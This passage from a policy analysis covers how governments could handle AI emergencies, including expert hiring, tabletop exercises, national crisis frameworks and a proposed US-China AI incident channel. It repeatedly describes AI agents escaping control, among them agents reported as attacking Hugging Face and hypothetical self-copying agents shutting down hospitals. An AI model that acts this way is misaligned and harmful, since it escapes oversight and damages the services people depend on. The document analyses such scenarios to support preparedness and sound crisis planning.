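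The items that are easy to arrange don't need that second step. A contact at the developer who can preserve records at night helps in all three hypothetical cases. Biologists who can assess a chatbot's answers help mainly in the outbreak case, and a full suspension clearly helps only in the agent case. Officials could arrange the contact this month without agreeing on which case is most likely.

### Hiring experts during a crisis

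Many of the missing capabilities depend on people who understand frontier models, and most of them don't work for the government. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, examined how quickly federal agencies could bring such people in. It found three promising routes, each with a serious drawback:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, and share the cost of their salaries. It excludes for-profit companies, and therefore the frontier developers.
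- An agency can appoint someone from a company as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to ordinary competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work. It has no way to share the cost, so a well-paid engineer might have to take a large pay cut.

Even these expedited routes usually take three to six months. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and the attack lasted about three days. If an agency had started hiring an expert the day it began, that person would have started work between mid-October and the following January.

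Security clearances can take longer still. LawAI estimates several months for Secret clearance, and six months to more than a year for Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence. Much of this work would require clearances that only US citizens can obtain, which excludes many AI experts who live in the US but aren't citizens. Past drug use may disqualify others or discourage them from applying.

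Conflicts of interest are harder to fix, because the rules against them exist for a good reason. In the outbreak case, the best person to judge whether the chatbot's answers were dangerous may own shares in its developer or in a competitor. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, and restrictions on their later employment could last much longer than the work.

The government needs its own experts when it can't rely on the developer's judgement. In the agent case, if the developer reports that it has stopped every agent, hospitals will want someone with no stake in the answer to check before they reconnect. The government doesn't need to hire anyone for simple questions. In the radiological case, an engineer at the developer can explain the suspect's records by phone. An outside expert could also help on the first night, because although agencies normally can't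 accept unpaid work, federal law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten human life.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI thinks this is the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough on its own. The government could call up specialists quickly instead of spending months hiring them, but a developer in trouble would need any reservists on its own staff at the same time. The corps would therefore have to recruit from many employers, and its commanders would need to know which companies each reservist held shares in.

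Cheaper options could be in place sooner. Agencies could pay research organisations a retainer to keep experts with security clearances available at short notice, or add crisis work to existing contracts. The Office of Personnel Management could also create a Schedule A hiring category for AI emergencies without waiting for Congress. Its director, Scott Kupor, is well placed to do this because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

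By late 2026, staff losses at CISA and in the National Cyber Director's office had left the government with less expertise than it had recently. LawAI describes the teams at CAISI and other centres of federal AI expertise as typically small and overextended, and doubts that a government set on shrinking its workforce will hire many permanent specialists. An October commentary from Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), urged the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. LawAI's first recommendation is that each agency list the AI security experts it already has and the clearances they hold, which suggests there may be no reliable count.

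### What officials have practised

In a tabletop exercise, officials or executives talk through an invented crisis, which is an inexpensive way to find out what they don't know. RAND has built a series of these exercises around sudden developments in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task). Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time.

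*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that resembles a much worse version of the agent case. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 people played the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The participants first had to advise the president on a massive cyber-attack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

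The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A government would consider retaliating if it suspected China, but might want China's help if it suspected runaway software. Several doubted that any response would be effective once the agents had spread that far. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, back-ups for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

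The game's designers decided that officials would learn the answer after a week. That delay is realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But the game presents attribution mainly as a job for government analysts, although in the agent case a developer could provide the answer with one telephone call.

An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, gave the developer a more central role. According to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to deal with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. This is probably closer to what officials would face on the first night of a real incident, when an accident and an attack can look the same.

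RAND's biological scenario has had more participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. Participants' choices depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and whether to restrict AI models or target particular groups. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. These would help just as much in a natural outbreak, which is a reason to improve the existing health system before building much that is specific to AI.

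The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. It brought together senior experts in AI, biotechnology, international security and public health, according to NTI's *Report Launch*. In the scenario, extremists used AI to engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. The main lesson, according to NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, is that such misuse is a plausible near-term risk. The organisers wrote that risk into the scenario, so the exercise can't be evidence that it is plausible. That evidence has to come from laboratory studies and tests of AI models.

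In all these exercises, participants took the roles of senior government officials or expert advisers. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, held a different exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, in January 2025 that included people who answer emergency calls. Its announcement, *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), describes discussions among local, state and federal officials and companies at a working public safety centre. They considered threats from AI tools that existed then or were expected within a year, ranging from slower ambulance responses to long shutdowns. The announcement describes the event as a wake-up call but doesn't list the gaps that participants found, so other counties can learn little from it.

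Governments in Europe have tried the RAND format too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a frontier model for large-scale cyber-attacks, and the government had backed that model. That complication is useful because ministers might hesitate to suspend a product they had promoted.

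### What companies are planning for

Developers hold their own exercises. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyber-attack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, but such expectations are a poor basis for estimating its probability.

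The companies seem to be preparing mainly for the political consequences. Their planning includes worst-case scenarios, but according to Curi it focuses mostly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down after a catastrophe, and the companies want to influence the laws that politicians would pursue. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios that it doesn't regard as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

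This isn't necessarily cynical, since Congress may well write bad laws in the week after a disaster, and legislators who understand the technology would probably write better ones. But briefing Congress wouldn't help a hospital whose computers are failing. Companies may rehearse containment in private, and they have good reasons not to publish the details, but outsiders can't currently tell whether a developer has practised stopping its agents as carefully as explaining them.

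A joint exercise would give them better evidence. The developer, CISA and a few hospitals could work through the agent case together, with an observer who publishes the timings but not the technical weaknesses. The exercise would test how quickly the developer could warn the hospitals and whether they could act on the warning.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

A tabletop exercise is good at exposing disagreements and gaps in people's knowledge. It can reveal, for example, that the FBI's and CISA's representatives each expect the other agency to direct the search for the agents. Participants also meet people they may have to call later. RAND's researchers use their games to find questions, missing capabilities and plans that need to be written.

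An exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, and a few runs can't show what a real cabinet would decide. The participants in RAND's American exercises represented an office but weren't bound by the views of the person who holds it, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They had two hours and a facilitator to keep them moving. In a real emergency they would be short of sleep, some of their information would be false, and the president might not want their advice. A group that calmly agrees to suspend an AI model in a game may hesitate when the suspension could cut off real hospitals.

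People in a discussion can also assume that things work. Someone says "we ask the developer to revoke the agents' passwords", everyone agrees, and the discussion moves on. Only a drill, in which people carry out the task, would reveal that one cloud company takes five hours to answer. In the agent case, a developer could place harmless test programs on machines rented from several cooperating cloud companies and ask its night staff to find and stop them all. The drill would show how long the staff took to stop the last program they found, and how many they missed.

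Even a realistic exercise that reveals the right problem may change nothing. In 2019 HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a months-long exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Officials still hadn't fixed the problem five months later, when the White House moved the lead from HHS to FEMA in the middle of the response to a real pandemic. Each problem revealed by an exercise therefore needs a deadline and a named person to fix it, and the next exercise should begin by testing the fix.

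## Other governments and coordination across borders

Most frontier developers are American, so most governments could not give orders to the company behind an AI emergency. They can still decide in advance which minister leads, when emergency procedures begin, and whom to call in Washington. China, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each made some of these decisions, but none appears to have arrangements that cover all three hypothetical cases.

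### How four governments assign responsibility

China has done the most, at least in its written plans. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2025 its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". That September, a national standards committee issued a response guide for companies that run generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out what to do at the preparation, monitoring, response and recovery stages.

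The Chinese government also has power over developers. Before releasing a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must register it and pass a security assessment, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can order a service to suspend operations. The State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious emergencies of any kind. If the chatbot in the outbreak case ran in China, officials could probably take it offline the same day.

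But being listed does not amount to having a response plan, and the guide is only advisory. Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Officials used to removing political content could easily remove a chatbot but might not notice that its biology answers were dangerous. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, so a suspension order wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

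Australia's crisis framework gives each hazard it lists a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. AI isn't on the list, although the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 says the framework will handle AI incidents. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors warn that officials could default to the cyber arrangements, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. Those arrangements cover events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or data, so they wouldn't cover a chatbot teaching someone to make a pathogen.

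This argument is convincing for the outbreak case but weaker for runaway agents. Grundy and Sadler say that when a model escapes and copies itself, the harm comes from its own behaviour, not from a compromised system. But agents that disable a hospital's computers have affected the availability of those computers, and the cybersecurity minister would be a sensible lead. In the Medicare portal case, no plan could have helped much until OpenAI told the Australian government what its agents had done, so a missing category wasn't the main problem there either.

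Grundy and Sadler want the framework to include AI incidents as a category with its own crisis plan. The plan would specify who can authorise measures such as restricting a model or isolating affected systems. Under the plan, developers and data centre operators would also meet the officials who would have to convene them in a crisis. Perhaps their most useful suggestion is to make sure Australia's critical infrastructure law covers the companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. Ministers would then have some power over machines in Australia, even when the developer is in California.

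In Britain, each kind of emergency has a lead department. The health department leads on outbreaks, for example, and the Home Office on terrorism. Ministers meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, when an emergency is too big for one department. Runaway AI agents would probably have no clear lead department, because they could concern the departments responsible for technology, cyber security and health. Britain's AI Security Institute knows the leading models well, but it tests them by agreement with the developers and can't give the developers orders.

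British ministers' broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and they lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them. Ministers didn't use this power even for COVID-19, and it would have little effect on a company with no staff or computers in the UK.

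Britain's official risk assessment leaves out risks with less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues say that the assessment and the public risk register also treat AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment partly makes up for this, because capabilities such as treating thousands of casualties are useful whatever the cause. It examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team challenged the results. But a general assessment may reveal little about whether ministers could get an American company to stop a model at short notice.

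The EU has clearer legal powers over foreign developers than Britain or Australia, but no fast way to use them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand a general-purpose model's documentation, evaluate the model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

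The Commission would normally evaluate a model before requiring such a measure, and it may open a dialogue with the provider first. The AI Act sets no emergency timetable for these steps. It also generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the developer in the agent case could argue that the Act doesn't apply to its agents. Hospitals and police answer to national governments, which would run the rest of the response. The EU's code of practice may be more useful before an emergency than during one. According to Zhang and colleagues, it asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have defined, so that authorities can prepare.

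| | Who decides | On what trigger | With what power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The State Council in the gravest emergencies; the Cyberspace Administration for AI services | Severity, on a scale of four levels | Registration and assessment before release; suspension of a service |
| Australia | The minister responsible for the hazard | The plan for that hazard; none for AI | None specific to AI; some emergency powers over critical infrastructure |
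| United Kingdom | The lead department, or ministers meeting in COBR | Ministers' judgement | None specific to AI; temporary regulations under the 2004 Act |
| European Union | The Commission for models; national governments for the response | A serious risk from a model, or a breach of the Act | Evaluation, restriction, withdrawal and fines |

### When the developer, the victims and the servers are in different countries

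Suppose that in the agent case the developer is in California, the hospitals are in Australia, and the agents run on computers rented from a company in Frankfurt. American officials have some legal power over the developer, and German officials can act against the data centre. All the casualties would be in Australia, but the Australian government has power only over the hospitals and could do almost nothing to stop the agents.

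| Who has information | Whom they have to tell | How soon | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | California's emergency office, and the EU's AI Office if the Act applies | From 24 hours to 15 days, if the event is reportable | It has no clear duty to tell anyone in Australia |
| The larger Australian hospitals | Australia's cyber security agency | 12 hours, if the effect is significant | They don't know where the attack comes from |
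| The Frankfurt company | Germany's cyber security agency | 24 hours for a first warning of a significant incident | It may see only a customer who pays on time |
| The US government | Nobody, under any treaty on AI | No deadline | It may know the cause and say nothing |

Everyone in the table could obey the law while the Australian government spent days looking for a criminal gang. The developer has the most useful information, but Australia, where people need it most, is the only country the developer has no clear duty to inform.

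Police have a partial solution. Each member of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keeps a contact point that answers day and night, and all three countries in this example are members. The Australian police could ask their German colleagues that evening to preserve the data on the rented machines, but only if they knew about the machines. The network exists to help criminal investigations, not to coordinate a shutdown. German officials would have to find a power in their own law to disconnect the machines, or persuade the company to do it.

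The developer should therefore call the Australian government directly, and CISA at the same time, as soon as it suspects that its agents are in Australian hospitals. CISA can then alert Germany. Waiting for American officials to pass on the warning would send it through at least one more office, and the first official to hear it might want a superior's permission before telling a foreign government that an American company had caused the trouble. Grundy and Sadler ask for practical lines of communication between Australia and the United States for this reason. A list of duty officers in perhaps twenty countries would be a modest start.

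Other governments also need warning before a model is suspended. The Fable 5 order in June cut off Anthropic's customers abroad within hours. A hospital in Sydney that relied on a model would need as much notice of an American suspension as a hospital in Ohio.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An Australian official who received a late warning from an American company would be angry but would probably believe it, while a Chinese official might not believe it. If the hospitals were in Guangzhou, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government was attacking China.

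The United States and China have been discussing an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in taking the talks further until the debut of Mythos in spring 2026 alarmed both governments.

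On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Export controls had derailed the talks in Switzerland, and leaving them out seems to have worked, since Trump and Xi agreed on a channel during Xi's visit to Washington that week.

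*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements side by side, and they are nearly identical. Both announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government in November. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

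The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents but left important details open. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, notes that the White House gave no starting date and didn't explain which incidents would justify a call or what the two sides would tell each other. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

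The dialogue grew out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place in September under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. The dialogue therefore has powerful sponsors who meet often, but neither man runs an operations centre, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt discussions about AI accidents.

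On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods of testing models before release, and that he had "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new limits would test relations between the two countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned.

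Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account of the meeting says Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI.

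The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it decided. The two presidents have agreed to the channel, but there is no public sign yet of a telephone number, a definition or a duty officer.

### What a caller would have to prove

Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* broadly agree on what the channel should be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital, which is almost exactly the agent case. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach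 both leaders quickly.

Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. Getting companies to report is probably the biggest practical obstacle. If the developer in the agent case has told nobody, the American duty officer has nothing to pass on, however good the line to Beijing is.

Once the American officials know what happened, they still have to convince the Chinese government. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that it's unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A denial alone would provide little assurance, because an attacker would deny it too.

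American officials could share the traces the agents leave and instructions for stopping them, which an attacker would be reluctant to give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that the United States would hand over working instructions after nine in ten accidents but only one in ten attacks. If the instructions arrive and work, the officials should raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 90%. A denial would leave that estimate at 50% if they thought it equally likely in either case.

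This wouldn't remove all suspicion, because a clever attacker might sacrifice some of its agents to protect the rest. But the instructions would help the hospitals whatever Chinese officials believed about American motives. The instructions are most persuasive if they arrive before the hospitals have noticed anything, since an attacker would be unlikely to announce the attack in advance.

### When hotlines go unanswered

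Washington and Moscow opened a direct communications line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders, before they could draw their own conclusions, that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate.

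American calls to China have gone less well. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island. For hours, Chinese officials didn't answer the US ambassador's calls. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the Americans had used their hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

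A government can also withdraw from a communication channel in protest. The US and Chinese navies and air forces have met since 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents at sea. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The channel was closed for about 20 months because of a political dispute, and accidents are most dangerous during such disputes.

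Military contacts between China and the US had improved by November 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Chinese and US officers held talks on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The best time to set up a hotline for AI incidents is when relations are good, but neither government can tell at that point whether the other will answer it once relations worsen.

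Calls probably go unanswered partly because the person who picks up needs permission to speak. Calls to an AI incident line would be more likely to be answered if technicians staffed it and the rules allowed them to accept a warning without discussing blame. A duty officer in Beijing could then forward a list of machines to disconnect while the foreign ministry decided on its diplomatic response.

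### What duties to notify have achieved

Hotlines are optional, but governments have a duty to notify others of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They wrote or revised both sets of rules after somebody had withheld information. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The rest of Europe learned of it two days later, when instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation, and the Soviet government announced an accident only that evening. In September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety.

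SARS was the warning case for disease. The first patients fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government didn't report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until the following February. Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations. A country now has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it could be an international emergency.

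Even under the new rules, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health commission's website, not from a formal notification. It asked for details the next day and received an answer on 3 January. That was far quicker than in 2003, and much of the improvement came from a rule that lets the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them.

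Outsiders had ways to detect both nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. After Chernobyl, Swedish technicians could measure the radiation and trace the wind, and doctors abroad would eventually have recognised a new disease. Runaway AI agents are harder to trace, because victims can see that someone has broken in but not whose software did it, so a government would have a better chance of concealing an AI accident than the Soviet Union had of concealing Chernobyl. AI therefore needs a strong duty to notify, but governments would also be more tempted to ignore that duty than in the other two fields.

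Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new variant of the COVID virus, omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reports an escape of AI agents, other countries might likewise ban the developer's products. Countries that want early warnings would have to promise not to punish the countries that give them, at least during the first few days.

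### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House proposes that governments draft treaties and agreements before a crisis, arguing that crises tend to activate existing arrangements rather than produce new ones. Each draft would fix its purpose and main obligations but leave other components for governments to choose to suit the crisis. Governments could agree on a text without signing it, and postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays.

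The second part of the proposal doesn't depend on treaties. International bodies could write their own protocols for crises that affect their work. For example, the Financial Stability Board, through which the major economies monitor threats to the financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital technologies could prepare a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. The national AI safety institutes, which already test models together, could form rapid-response teams of experts, starting with countries that trust one another.

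Chatham House wants each country to have emergency powers that take effect automatically when pre-defined triggers occur. Officials could demand data, impose temporary restrictions and open international channels, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. It makes sense to open the channels automatically, but restricting a model should still require a separate decision.

Its main example of a ready-made agreement is an American-led draft on refrigerant gases. Governments adopted it years later, in Kigali in 2016, as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. This shows that an old draft can become useful when politics changes, but refrigerants do their damage over decades, so governments did not need an agreement overnight.

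Chernobyl is a better test, and it supports only half of the proposal. Governments adopted the nuclear convention within five months of the accident, partly because experts had already written voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1985. But those guidelines didn't get the Soviet government to alert other countries on the day the reactor exploded. A written agreement seems to help most with what governments do after a crisis, while the response on the first day seems to depend on people who have permission to alert other governments and have practised doing it.

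### Would governments share the facts?

The most serious objection to all these arrangements is that governments won't tell one another damaging facts about their own developers. They compete over AI, and an accident reveals weakness. The government may also be promoting the products of the company at fault abroad, and its armed forces may rely on that company as a supplier. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reports that he doesn't want to share America's lead with China, and Triolo thinks how long an incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

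Much of the objection concerns information that nobody abroad would need. In the agent case, Chinese or Australian technicians would need to know when the agents escaped, which systems they attack, what traces they leave, and how to stop them. A notice could tell them this without including the model's parameters, its design, or an account of why the developer's safeguards failed, so it would reveal little about how to build a frontier model.

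One of those items might still be valuable to a rival. If the agents got into the hospitals through an unknown software flaw, describing their method would also disclose the flaw, which an intelligence agency may have wanted to keep for its own use. But once the agents have used the flaw on foreign computers, technicians there can study the attack and may well find the flaw themselves. Keeping it secret would then gain a few days at most, while leaving the hospitals at greater risk.

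The objection is much stronger in the outbreak case. A government might reasonably refuse to announce that a particular chatbot gives useful answers about pathogens, because other attackers would try it. Yet health and police officials abroad would want to know whether anyone in their country had received the same answers. The developer could send each country the account details of only its own suspicious users. This might be acceptable for a democracy with independent courts, after a lawyer had reviewed the request. But an authoritarian government's secret police could receive a list of people who had only asked a chatbot about biology, some of whom might be dissidents. A channel with such a government should carry warnings about diseases and software, but not users' names.

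Countries therefore don't all need the same agreement. The United States and Australia could share traces, suspects and technical staff, building on decades of intelligence cooperation. The United States and China are unlikely to send each other much more than a one-page notice about escaped agents, but that would cover the accident they are most likely to mistake for an attack. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations can support. If he's right, the two governments could still fill in the details of their existing agreement by defining one kind of incident, naming the people who will answer calls, and placing a test call every month.
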